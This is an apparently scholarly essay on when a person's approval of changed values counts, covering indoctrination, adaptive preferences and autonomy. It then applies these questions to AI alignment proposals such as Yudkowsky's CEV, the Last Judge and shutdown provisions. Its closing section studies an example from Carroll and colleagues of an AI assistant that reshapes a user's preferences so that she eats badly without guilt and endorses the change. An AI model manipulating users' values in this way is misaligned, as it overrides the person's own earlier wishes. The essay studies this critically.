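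Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, also wants to rely on actual values, but he thinks they can be defective. He holds that a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of match what she values at that time. He rejects using an informed advisor to define well-being, because an advisor who means to help must already have some idea of what would be good for the person. He thinks the advisor can be a useful guide once we supply that idea from elsewhere.

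Shogenji bases his guidance on the fact that people's circumstances reshape their values. He writes W(*x* | *y*) for a person's well-being in condition *x*, judged by the values she would have in condition *y*. To choose between two lives, he compares W(*x* | *x*) for each, so she judges each life by the values she would have while living it. A choice is *ratified* if no available alternative has a higher W(*x* | *x*). Otherwise she regrets it, in his technical sense, and the values that led her to choose it are defective.

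He gives the example of someone who is equally drawn to a musician's life and to one of indolence and indulgence. A musician tends to grow fonder of music, while an idle person gets bored. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Life under judgment | By the musician's values | By the idler's values |
|---|---|---|
| Modestly successful musician | 8 | 2 |
| Indolence and indulgence | 1 | 4 |

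The idler prefers his own life, which he rates 4, to a musician's, which he rates 2, because he hates the thought of practising. He would pass an approval test. Shogenji instead compares the musician's 8 with the idler's 4 and recommends music. Shogenji's test is therefore stricter than self-endorsement, and it can count against a life that the person living it would not exchange.

This test does not help when the corruption is thorough, though. Suppose the convert's life scores 9 by the group's values, and his old life would score 7 by his old values. Going on the retreat then passes the test, and staying at home is the choice he would regret. Taking Arneson's pill, which makes a man care only about science and leaves him more satisfied by every subjective measure, also passes. To do well by this test, a manipulator needs to make people more content than they would otherwise have been.

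The result is stranger when the two sets of values have little in common. Shogenji thinks there may then be no fact about which life is better, in which case both are ratified and the person may choose either without regret. But we would expect a thorough conversion to leave a man with values that have little in common with his former ones. The more completely the leaders replace what he cares about, the harder it is to show by any comparison that he is worse off.

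Shogenji would not treat these cases as counterexamples. He thinks intuitive judgments about imaginary cases should play no role in assessing theories of well-being, partly because people from different cultures have such different ideas of a good life. He even suggests that in uncertain times it can be sensible to keep one's values malleable, so that one can more quickly stop wanting what turns out to be unattainable. By that standard, the fox's change of desire would be prudent, though slow.

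### Why listen to a hypothetical self?

Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, the source of the watch analogy, argues against the practice of idealizing desires. In Sobel's summary, subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to defer to people's actual desires, since they believe a person's good must engage her as she is, but actual desires give hopeless answers in too many cases. Idealized desires give better answers, but Enoch thinks the only good reasons for preferring them require subjectivists to give up their view.

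Enoch doesn't think better answers are enough to justify idealizing, because someone could devise many theories to fit the answers we already want. He also doesn't think it is justified by people's ordinary habit of imagining an option vividly before they judge it, because he thinks they do this on the tacit assumption that there is something to get right. Sobel says that many of the best-known idealizers openly revise our ordinary idea of value, and so fall under the exception Enoch allows.

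Sobel's main answer is that a person with a false picture of something wants it only as she imagines it. The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart wants a happy marriage to a man who does not exist. Accurate information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object, so subjectivists can prefer informed desires without presupposing that some objects are better than others. This also does not make a person's good alien to her. When parents say "try it, you might like it", they appeal to something about the child, even though the child does not yet want the food.

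This seems a good reason to correct the sweetheart case, but it gives us no reason to remove the Deferential Wife's pride. She has served her husband for twenty years and knows exactly what it is like, so her desire is about as accurate as a desire can be. If we also require her to appreciate her equal worth, or to have grown up free of pressure, we need a reason other than accuracy. Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it cannot provide the perfect forecast, and he does not claim to have answered every doubt about whether any can.

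The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who once leaned towards idealized values as an account of what people should care about, asks how anyone could choose the right procedure for idealizing them. The problem arises even for full information, which looks like the most neutral choice. Suppose that a novel with no false statements or bad arguments turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her informed self has read it. An informed self who hasn't read the novel lacks some information, but one who has will say that it showed her a better way to live.

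The altruist could choose the procedure she favours now, much as coherent extrapolated volition appeals to the people we wish we were. But she may be torn about that too, and her present preferences about procedures could be as mistaken as her others. Or she could choose the procedure her idealized self would favour. Carlsmith objects that this is circular and that far too many procedures would pass. For example, a brainwasher could easily instil the belief that brainwashing is how people come to see the truth.

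Carlsmith concludes that a hypothetical self has authority over a person's values only if she grants it. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject this self. What the friend would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith compares our hypothetical selves to candidate advisors, whom we can trust to different degrees. If none of a person's remotely plausible informed selves would spend their lives eating bricks, he has a good reason not to do so either. Where these selves disagree, he may have to make a choice that partly creates his values, and Carlsmith admits that he has not fully worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

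This is useful to someone who has not yet gone on the retreat. He can predict that he would be grateful afterward, and refuse anyway, without having to show that his future self would have made a mistake. It is less useful to anyone whose values have already changed, because people use their current values to choose their advisors. If we offered the Deferential Wife a choice among her informed selves, she might well defer to her husband's preference.

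## Independent constraints and what justifies them

The Deferential Wife would choose an advisor by the values in question, so we need an independent constraint to discount her approval. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly while trying to explain when a person's values are her own. They disagree about what such a constraint may presuppose. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes a deep rift between theorists who state the conditions of autonomy in purely structural or procedural terms and those who also require that a person be able to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to her choices.

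### How people come to hold a value, and keep it

The main procedural constraints are these:

- *No hidden causes.* A value fails if the explanation of why the person holds it has to stay hidden from her in order to be the explanation. This is Colburn's condition.
- *No bypassing.* A value fails if someone instilled it by means that went around the person's ability to assess it, as the brainwashers did with Mele's Beth.
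- *Open criticism.* A value passes only if the person can still meet people who reject it, see how they live, and answer them.
- *Reversibility.* A value passes only if the person could return to her earlier outlook and way of life if she came to want to.

Open criticism and reversibility matter after the change because they give someone who has changed for the worse a chance to find out and correct it.

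The philosopher Andrea Westlund defends a version of the open-criticism condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes her example of two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to take up her critics' challenges, even if their arguments never convince her, and Westlund counts only that woman as self-governing. But people who have embraced oppressive norms are often confident in defending them, and the convert might spend every Saturday arguing for his group's doctrine door to door.

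Marina Oshana puts more weight on what people can do. She denies that a woman living under the Taliban is autonomous, even if the woman endorses her situation, because she cannot travel, earn money or decide about her children's schooling without a man's permission. By contrast, she considers a competent prisoner who has just been released autonomous, even if he would rather go back to prison. Khader (2020) describes a group of feminist views, including Oshana's, on which merely having to resist or negotiate with oppression is evidence of compromised autonomy. Diana Meyers objects that some people thrive on defying their society. On these views, their having to defy it would still be evidence that their autonomy is compromised.

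### Self-worth and oppressive norms

One substantive constraint is a minimum level of capabilities. A person's approval of a change does not count if the change leaves them without the basics on a list like Nussbaum's, or below what Khader calls basic flourishing.

Paul Benson proposed a condition on how people regard themselves. In his 1994 example, an excitable and imaginative woman is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, treats her temperament as a mental illness, and the medical establishment supports him. She becomes disoriented and loses her sense of self-worth. In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, Allen discusses this kind of "gaslighting" as an objection to the view that people act freely if, on reflection, they would accept the process that formed their motives. The woman would accept it because, as far as she knows, her husband was right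 about her.

Benson thinks she can still reason well but is not autonomous. On his view, a person is autonomous only if she regards herself as competent to answer for what she does, by standards she thinks others could fairly apply to her. This condition doesn't restrict her other values, and it lets her decide which standards are fair. Natalie Stoljar objects with the case of a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks and regularly feels bad about them. The student may feel competent to answer for herself by the fashion industry's standards, because she thinks those standards apply to her. The convert would also gladly answer for his whole life by the standards of the doctrine.

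Stoljar wants a stronger condition to accommodate what she calls the "feminist intuition" that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, explains Stoljar's main example, Kristin Luker's interviews with women who could get contraception and knew how to use it, but took risks that led to unwanted pregnancies and abortions. Luker argued that they had weighed the costs and benefits rationally. The women cited the norms that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex and that having children makes her worthier, among others. Stoljar thinks the women could pass every procedural test but are still not autonomous, because they have absorbed false norms so thoroughly that they cannot see the norms are false.

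Elizabeth Sperry replies that some of the women may have absorbed nothing of the kind. In the 1960s, women had strong economic reasons to marry, and a woman who wanted a husband might have to prove her fertility to him, whatever she thought of the idea. Another of the women stopped using contraception because the responsibility kept her from enjoying sex.

Lee's own objection concerns a man who has learned that husbands should dominate their wives, by force if necessary. Like the women, he has absorbed a false norm that he cannot recognise as false, so on Stoljar's account he is no more autonomous than they are. Lee finds this implausible and argues that autonomy also depends on social standing. But it may be right to treat him and the women alike when asking what people's approval of their own values can show. His satisfaction with his upbringing is poor evidence that it was good, even if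 we hold him fully responsible for how he treats his wife.

### When injustice shaped the preference

Oppressive norms can leave people with preferences that look harmless or even admirable. Virginia Woolf described an "Angel in the House" who took the leg if there was chicken and, if there was a draught, sat in it. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) suggests that if a man in a fairly equal society came to prefer such self-sacrifice after reflection, we might find it strange but almost praiseworthy. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that if a preference is genuine and its content is untroubling, the fault must lie in its history.

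Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, tries to identify which histories make a preference less than fully autonomous. Outside influence cannot be enough, because then nobody's preferences would be their own. A list of bad influences, such as coercion and manipulation, would not explain why they belong together, and he doubts that anyone can define them without using moral terms. He also rejects judging preferences by their content alone. If someone used unjust means to change a person's preferences from bad to good, Enoch thinks the new preferences would still not be fully autonomous.

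Enoch's own condition is both historical and moral. A person's preference is not fully autonomous if an injustice done to them shaped it in the relevant way, even if they endorse it. He considers a woman in a society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands can eat more than they need. She has come to prefer this arrangement and wholeheartedly approves of her preference. Enoch thinks her approval may only show how deep the oppression goes. If she went hungry for her husband purely out of love, in a place where nobody expected it, her preference could be autonomous.

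The fox passes this test because nobody wronged him by putting the grapes out of reach. Enoch thinks there may be something irrational about the fox's preference, since the pain of wanting the grapes is not evidence about the grapes, but he treats that as a separate fault. If the fox had been entitled to grapes within his reach and someone had moved them away, his loss of interest would not be autonomous.

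An injustice can be part of a preference's history without undermining the preference's autonomy. Suppose kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with a piano and not much else, and he comes to love playing. Enoch thinks this preference can be fully autonomous because the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to it. He admits that he cannot say exactly how an injustice must shape a preference to make it non-autonomous. The loss of autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. A person may also be able to restore a preference's autonomy, perhaps by understanding where the preference came from and endorsing it anyway.

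Pettigrew offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society has always preferred to solve his own problems. He cannot end the persecution alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists and over time comes to value working together more than succeeding by himself. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the man lacks autonomy when he acts on it. Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own. But the hungry wife may also have built her life around her sacrifice, so Enoch would need to explain why her endorsement does not make her preference her own.

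Pettigrew also suspects that the account is circular. He imagines a society in which women's roles require them to care for others and men's roles reward them for pursuing their own interests. Men and women develop moderately different preferences to match their roles, and everyone gets what they want. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether those preferences are defective, but on Enoch's account, whether they are defective depends on whether the society is oppressive. One could break the circle by holding that it is unjust to assign roles by sex, whatever anyone prefers. This fits Enoch's view that a full explanation of which preferences are defective needs a full theory of injustice. But then people who disagree about justice will also disagree about whose approval to discount.

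### Five cases

The table applies these constraints to five people. The fox has talked himself into believing the grapes are sour. The contented woman knows that she was brought up to expect little, and says so cheerfully. The convert's group now feeds him well and would let him leave, and its creed oppresses nobody, but it still keeps him away from critics. The clinic gave the addict medicine that blocked her craving, and she now lives as she likes. The student's school taught her to read, weigh evidence and care about people she will never meet.

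The top row shows the verdicts most people would probably want. "Fail" means we should discount the person's approval, and "wrong" marks a result that conflicts with the top row.

| Constraint | Fox | Contented woman | Convert | Recovered addict | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected verdict | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No hidden causes | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
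| No bypassing | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| Open criticism | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reversibility | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass | Fail (wrong) |
| Capability floor | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
| Self-worth | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
| No oppressive norms | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
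| No shaping by injustice | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail | Pass, if the court order was just | Pass |

Some of these errors are less serious than they look. Enoch, for instance, says that injustice is only one of several things that can make a preference less than autonomous, so he can agree that the fox's preference is flawed for another reason.

The student's education would fail a test of reversibility, because a good education is hard to undo. She cannot look at a street sign without reading it, and she is unlikely to stop caring about strangers now that she understands how they live. The fox's appetite, by contrast, might come back as soon as someone lowered the vine. Reversibility is more useful as a precaution, because someone who does not know whether a change will be good has a reason to prefer one she can undo.

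The ban on bypassing gets both cases wrong. It rules out the addict's change because her medicine did not work by persuading her, and it allows the convert's because his leaders gave him arguments. A revised condition could forbid only influences that leave people less able to reason, as lack of sleep does. That would give the right result in both cases, but we would then need a view of what good reasoning is, and the convert thinks his own has improved.

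Everyone in the table meets Benson's condition. He designed it for people who have lost confidence in themselves, but a skilful indoctrinator usually builds up recruits' confidence.

On Enoch's condition, the addict's result depends on whether the court had the right to send her to the clinic. Some of the writers on paternalism discussed earlier hoped her later gratitude would settle this, but for Enoch we have to settle it first to know how much weight her gratitude deserves. The student's pass also depends on how her school came to teach her well. Pettigrew imagines a society that believes men are naturally wise, so it never corrects boys but criticises girls whenever they are selfish or cruel. The girls grow up with better values than the boys because the society is sexist, and those values would apparently fail Enoch's condition.

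The ban on hidden causes gets only the contented woman wrong, and Enoch's condition would exclude her, so a test that combined the two would match every expected verdict. Matching only five cases is not very impressive. The convert would also reject the top row, because he thinks his own approval should count. He could reasonably ask why anyone should choose constraints by how well they fit other people's opinion of him.

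### A dilemma about authority

The convert's question leads to a general problem for anyone who believes that a person's good depends only on what that person values:

1. A constraint lets us discount some people's approval, so something must give it the authority to do so.
2. That authority comes either from the values of the person we are judging or from somewhere else.
3. If it comes from her values, a thorough enough change can alter those values too, and the constraint then lapses or changes to suit.
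4. If it comes from somewhere else, her good no longer depends only on what she values.
5. So if her good does depend only on what she values, no constraint can reliably exclude corruption.

Before the retreat, the convert thought that a belief was worth little if its holder had never heard the other side. He now thinks that outsiders are trying to tempt him away from the truth, so the requirement of open criticism no longer applies to him if it depends on his present values. Applying it anyway means judging that hearing critics is good for him, or that his approval is worth less without it, and he disagrees.

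Premise 4 also raises a worry about paternalism. If other people judge a person's good by a standard she does not share, they may feel entitled to impose it on her. The Deferential Wife would probably see Superson's requirement of equal worth as such an imposition.

The dilemma does not affect Nussbaum or Enoch, because they never claimed that everything rests on the person's own values. It is a serious problem for full-information theorists and anyone who thinks approval is what makes a change good. They can try to weaken premise 3, which concerns only thorough changes, or question whether premise 2 has to refer to the values the person holds now.

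### Using values that the change did not produce

Suppose the constraint is justified by values the convert held before the retreat. He hated being deceived, and he thought exhausted people should not make important decisions. By those standards, the retreat was a bad way to form beliefs. If he still holds these values, a critic can appeal to them without relying on anyone else's.

This doesn't help with the contented woman, who may have no such earlier values, and it can give the wrong answer when a person's earlier values were bad. A boy who grew up despising his neighbours may learn from a good teacher not to despise them, but his earlier values would count against the change.

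Susan Babbitt argues that even with full information, sound reasoning and a vivid imagination, the Deferential Wife would not choose autonomy over deference, because being inferior to men is part of her identity. She would first need a conversion in her sense of who she is. If Babbitt is right, the change that would help the wife most has little support in her present values. She would probably be glad of it afterward, so it would be self-ratifying too.

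One could instead judge the change by whatever values it left untouched. We would have to find out which values those are, and a skilful group may leave most of them alone. The convert can be as honest and generous as ever while directing all his generosity to the group. Enoch faces a related difficulty because he thinks people can make a preference their own by endorsing it, but only if the motives behind the endorsement are not defective in the same way. The hungry wife can therefore make her preference her own only if some of her motives are unaffected by injustice.

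### Several checks at once

A person who doubts any single constraint might still trust several together, if they are unlikely to go wrong in the same cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three constraints each pass 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, the proportion of good changes that pass all three is 0.9³, or about 73%, and the proportion of bad ones is 0.3³, or about 3%. If half of all changes are good, the probability that a change that passes all three is good is

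0.729 / (0.729 + 0.027) ≈ 0.96.

But if all three constraints go wrong in exactly the same cases, the second and third add nothing, and the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Even when the errors are independent, more than a quarter of good changes fail at least one constraint.

The checks are most likely to go wrong together where people most need them. For example, leaders who control a whole village can decide which critics its children meet, what the children learn about their own upbringing and whether they can afford to leave. It helps to include a check that the leaders do not control, such as a doctor's examination or interviews with people who left years ago.

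Combining checks makes corruption harder to miss, but it does not answer the question about authority, because estimating the 90% and 30% figures would again require a separate standard for which changes were good.

### Signs of error

A subjectivist could treat the constraints as warning signs without changing the definition of a person's good. Hidden causes and closed-off options would then be reasons to suspect that someone has made a mistake, just as a fever is a reason to suspect an infection even though health doesn't consist in having a normal temperature.

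This fits the fox, whose belief about the grapes is false, better than it fits the Deferential Wife. If what is good for her depends on what she values, and she values serving her husband, an unjust upbringing explains why she has this value but doesn't show that it is mistaken.

Enoch makes a similar point about theories on which satisfying preferences is part of what makes a life go well. If a preference is like an itch, its history makes no difference, because an itch gives a person a reason to scratch however she came to have it. History matters more if preferences are responses to reasons, because people can respond to reasons badly. But someone who believes in such reasons could use them to define a person's good directly, and Enoch doubts that there would still be much motive to define it by preferences.

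The subjectivist could reply that the wife is mistaken about what she would value under better conditions. This brings back idealization, and we would again have to choose which conditions count as better. Looking for warning signs still makes sense in practice, though. Someone without a theory of well-being can reasonably avoid a retreat where nobody is allowed to sleep or phone home.

### Accepting an objective standard

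One can also accept that some things are good or bad for people whatever they value. Stoljar needs a claim like this when she calls a norm false. Susan Wolf applies a similar idea to responsibility with the example of JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values wholeheartedly. She thinks he is not free or responsible because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. This standard lets us discount JoJo's approval of his upbringing even if his desires don't conflict.

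Benson objects that making autonomy depend on wanting the right things confuses ruling oneself with ruling oneself correctly, since a bad choice can still be a person's own. This is a good reason not to define autonomy by the content of a person's values. It is a weaker objection to using an objective standard to judge whether a change was good for someone, because a person can freely make a bad choice.

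The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Enoch thinks that if injustice shaped a woman's preference, respect for her autonomy, in the sense of living by her own commitments, gives others less reason, and perhaps none, to leave her alone when she acts on it. He calls this conclusion dangerous, but adds that it is not itself a reason to interfere. She may still be entitled to the last word about her own life, which Enoch treats as a separate value. Interference is also expensive and often fails, and outsiders are bad at distinguishing preferences shaped by injustice from sensible choices among bad options.

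That last difficulty matters in Enoch's discussion of Mormon polygamy, an example from Mill. A woman may become a man's third wife because she prefers it to being single in a community that looks down on single women. If so, forbidding the marriage would take away her best option and leave the community as it was. Her consent to the marriage also does not show that she accepts having only those two options. A government could try to give her better options without having to decide whether her preferences are really hers.

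Someone can therefore accept an objective standard without being committed to forcing it on others. But they must hold that some contented people are wrong about their own lives, and they need grounds for this beyond their own approval of the standard.

### Lives that are not mistaken

A subjectivist can refuse to make that claim, and accept that some people whose lives we dislike are making no mistake. The philosopher Sharon Street defends this position in a 2009 paper about what she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*. One, borrowed from Gibbard, is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Another, borrowed from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Each has all the facts, reasons perfectly and holds no other values that conflict with his eccentric one.

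Many philosophers think such people are obviously mistaken about what they have reason to do, and conclude that reasons cannot depend entirely on a person's own values. Street thinks the cases mislead us because we imagine them in too little detail. A real sadist usually cares about other things too, such as his friends or his reputation, and those concerns may give him reasons to stop. A sadist with no such concerns would be very unlike any human being we know. Street thinks it is much less strange to say that this person is making no mistake, and we can still think he is dreadful and lock him up.

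The convert is a harder case for this reply than Street's eccentrics, because other people changed his values to serve their own purposes and his former self struggled against the change. The subjectivist can say that the leaders wronged the man who twice tried to leave, and she can try to close the retreat before the next group arrives. But if his conversion is complete, she cannot tell him that he is wrong to stay.

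The case of the hungry wife seems worse still. Enoch considers a defender of Frankfurt who says that if she has no desire to object to her hunger, there is no self for it to violate. He calls this picture especially depressing, because it would mean "oppression's absolute victory", and thinks we should accept it only if we have no alternative. A subjectivist might answer that we should expect some of oppression's victories to be absolute, which is a good reason to prevent them. The subjectivist can also point out that a real woman in this position would probably still feel hungry, and might want to live to see her grandchildren.

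## Self-endorsement in proposals for what AI should serve

Philosophers can leave open whether the convert is making a mistake, but someone who builds an AI to act on the convert's behalf has to decide which of his wishes it should serve. If it serves the wishes he now expresses, it will help his leaders recruit people for the next retreat.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) addressed this problem for everyone. He wanted to say what an extremely powerful AI should do, but he trusted no one, including himself, to write down the right moral principles for it. He proposed that the AI instead predict what people would want if they were improved in certain ways, and act where those wishes strongly agreed.

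In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, despite his decision. In harder cases, the AI would have to predict what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were, and had grown up further in the company of other people. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure. If the improved people would prefer a different procedure, or no such AI at all, the system should replace itself or shut down.

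### Which of Fred's desires count

People might object to the way the AI improves them, so Yudkowsky adds that their wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". In his example, Fred's volition should reflect only the desires and traits that Fred would want it to reflect. The AI has to determine whether Fred wants a given desire included before it determines what his volition recommends.

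Yudkowsky uses a planned murder to illustrate a neighbouring clause, about being more the people we wished we were, and the same case shows how this clause works. Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow even after he stops believing in celestial beings. The history of his thoughts shows that he hates Steve and that his talk of protecting people is a rationalisation. If he hated less, he would be horrified at having planned the murder. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

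This works because Fred is divided, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The AI can side with one part of him against another without applying an outside standard.

Now suppose that Fred first spends a month with a sect that regards Steve as an enemy of God. The leaders keep him tired and away from his friends. He comes home believing that it is holy to hate God's enemies, hopes to hate them more steadily as he grows older, and is grateful to the leaders for teaching him. When the AI asks whether he wants his hatred and his gratitude counted, he says yes to both. None of his ideals conflicts with the murder any longer, so the clause removes nothing that the sect put in. If Fred still has some fondness for Steve, the clause may even remove that, because he is ashamed of it and would want the AI to leave it out.

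Other parts of CEV might help. If the leaders had falsely told Fred that Steve poisoned a well, knowing more would correct that belief. Yudkowsky also did not want the AI to predict what people would become "alone in a padded cell", so it would have to model Fred talking to other people, perhaps including the sect's critics. But if Fred values hatred for its own sake, he has no false belief for the AI to correct, and his leaders may have taught him how to answer critics.

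Pooling everyone's wishes could give the indoctrinated an advantage. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Wishes backed by strong emotion or a settled philosophy would count for more, and the sect has given Fred both. His neighbours may only feel vaguely that people should leave Steve alone. Yudkowsky hopes that hatreds will mostly cancel out, because each group hates a different enemy, whereas the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. This cancelling would protect Steve from one sect among many, but not from a sect that had converted most of the world. Yudkowsky accepts that a selfish 80% of humanity might use CEV to make the other 20% grow up selfish too, and the 20% would presumably then approve of the change.

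A critic might tell the AI to improve Fred until he is wise. Yudkowsky replies that the AI can only learn what counts as wise from someone's judgment of wisdom. It cannot define wisdom as what Fred would call wise if he were wiser, because that is circular. It can work out what he would call wise if he knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that improved Fred, and so on. The sect does not control the first step, which relies on knowledge and speed, but every later step relies on the judgment of someone who began with its doctrine.

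### Should the past have a veto?

Another of the paper's safeguards depends on how *distant* an extrapolation is, meaning how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B. A medium-distance wish might take long education and argument before it seemed obvious to him, and a long-distance one would baffle him. Yudkowsky proposed that distant selves should have more power to forbid than to command. If our distant selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

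This limits what a corrupted distant self could make the AI do, but it could still do harm by forbidding things. For example, the distant version of the indoctrinated Fred might forbid anyone from closing the sect.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky makes the rule optional because he had come to think that building such compromises into the starting procedure would make it too hard for people to agree on a better one. The starting procedure might still include the rule if doing so did not get in the way of such improvements. Answering a question at the end, he still says he would not object to a procedure that respected long-distance vetoes.

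Another safeguard is a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who might look at the predicted outcome before anyone sets the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge would return a single bit, approving or rejecting the outcome, and so could not rewrite it. Yudkowsky applies the same principle to the programmers, who may switch the system off but not steer it, because steering it would amount to taking over the world.

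The Last Judge is an independent constraint. If the sect had converted everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates, those people would approve of the outcome, but the judge could still stop it. The judge lives in the present, however, and Yudkowsky asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?"

He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had gone. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state what they saw as a few white people's opinion that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would recoil at interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. A Last Judge from 1800 might well have rejected that future.

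Yudkowsky thinks that even a good future will horrify us in some way. If so, the judge's horror is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, because the judge would feel it whether the future was good or bad. The convert's approval is also weak evidence, because the convert would approve whether the change was good or bad. Yudkowsky still leaves open whether CEV needs a Last Judge, and defers the question to a future theory of AI safety.

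Yudkowsky is more relaxed about where the process ends. Different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. If several end points are satisfactory, his reaction is "okay. Whatever. As long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live." But people the sect had converted could also settle on a procedure that kept the sect in charge, and be content with it. This is Carlsmith's worry that far too many procedures would approve of themselves. Yudkowsky accepts only end points that are satisfactory and nice to live in, so he needs something besides self-consistency to exclude the sect.

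### What changed in the later version

In his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky describes three ways of improving a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more *reflectivity*, which means better self-knowledge and to some degree better self-control. He doesn't restate the clause about extrapolating people as they wish, but he does say that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. In the original case, we want Fred's ideals to control his hatred. But after the sect has indoctrinated him, more self-control would help him suppress his fondness for Steve.

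The later account also rejects letting an AI predict what people will think in a thousand years and act on that. Left to themselves, people might by then have altered their own brains and accidentally left everyone in a permanent state of bliss, to which they would presumably not object. Yudkowsky therefore wants to count only changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This procedural constraint would exclude the bliss, but it would not restore what indoctrination had taken from the person before the AI began.

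Arbital's version of the outside check is more elaborate. A single person might still give a verdict of 1 or 0, perhaps in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the verdict is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome. Yudkowsky worries that people who see more will be tempted to interfere. For example, if the ancient Greeks had built a CEV and looked at the result, they might have overridden it because it contained no glorious deaths in battle.

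He also suggests that the AI extrapolate the project's contributors and let them vote for or against humanity's CEV as a whole. If they voted against it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out every part of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would vote again, and if they still said no, the AI would shut down. This would remove a would-be tyrant, but it might not remove a sect that wanted to convert everyone for their own good, since its members do care about other people's welfare. The contributors' votes would also be extrapolated, so a flaw in the extrapolation could affect them too.

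In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a further objection, from Thomas Cederborg, to one way of combining people's wishes. In a "parliament" devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people's extrapolated selves bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For anyone else, the lottery is worth about

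0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Since that is worse than nothing, the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. A small cruel sect could then control the future without converting anyone. Yudkowsky adds that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV. Arbital had already described it as unsuitable for a first advanced AI, which should have a much more limited task.

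### An AI that changes what people want

CEV starts from the values people hold when it is switched on. But an assistant that people use every day can change their values while it works. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically.

In the usual model of an AI's decisions, the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person scores events by a reward function R_θ that depends on θ, and the AI's actions affect θ as well as the world:

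T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

This gives the probability that the world will move to *s′* and the person to θ′. The same event can now get two different scores, depending on which θ we use, and the model has no rule for choosing θ.

Their main example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. She tells it to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her health worries produces more satisfaction than nagging her. It therefore helps her become someone who eats badly without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied and endorses its influence, but the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

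Here are some invented scores for four things the assistant could do. I assume that only soothing changes what Alice wants.

| What the assistant does | By Alice's original preferences | By her guilt-free preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages healthy eating | 8 | 2 |
| Soothes her worries and orders burgers | −5 | 9 |
| Finds lower prices for what she already buys | 4 | 5 |
| Nothing | 3 | 4 |

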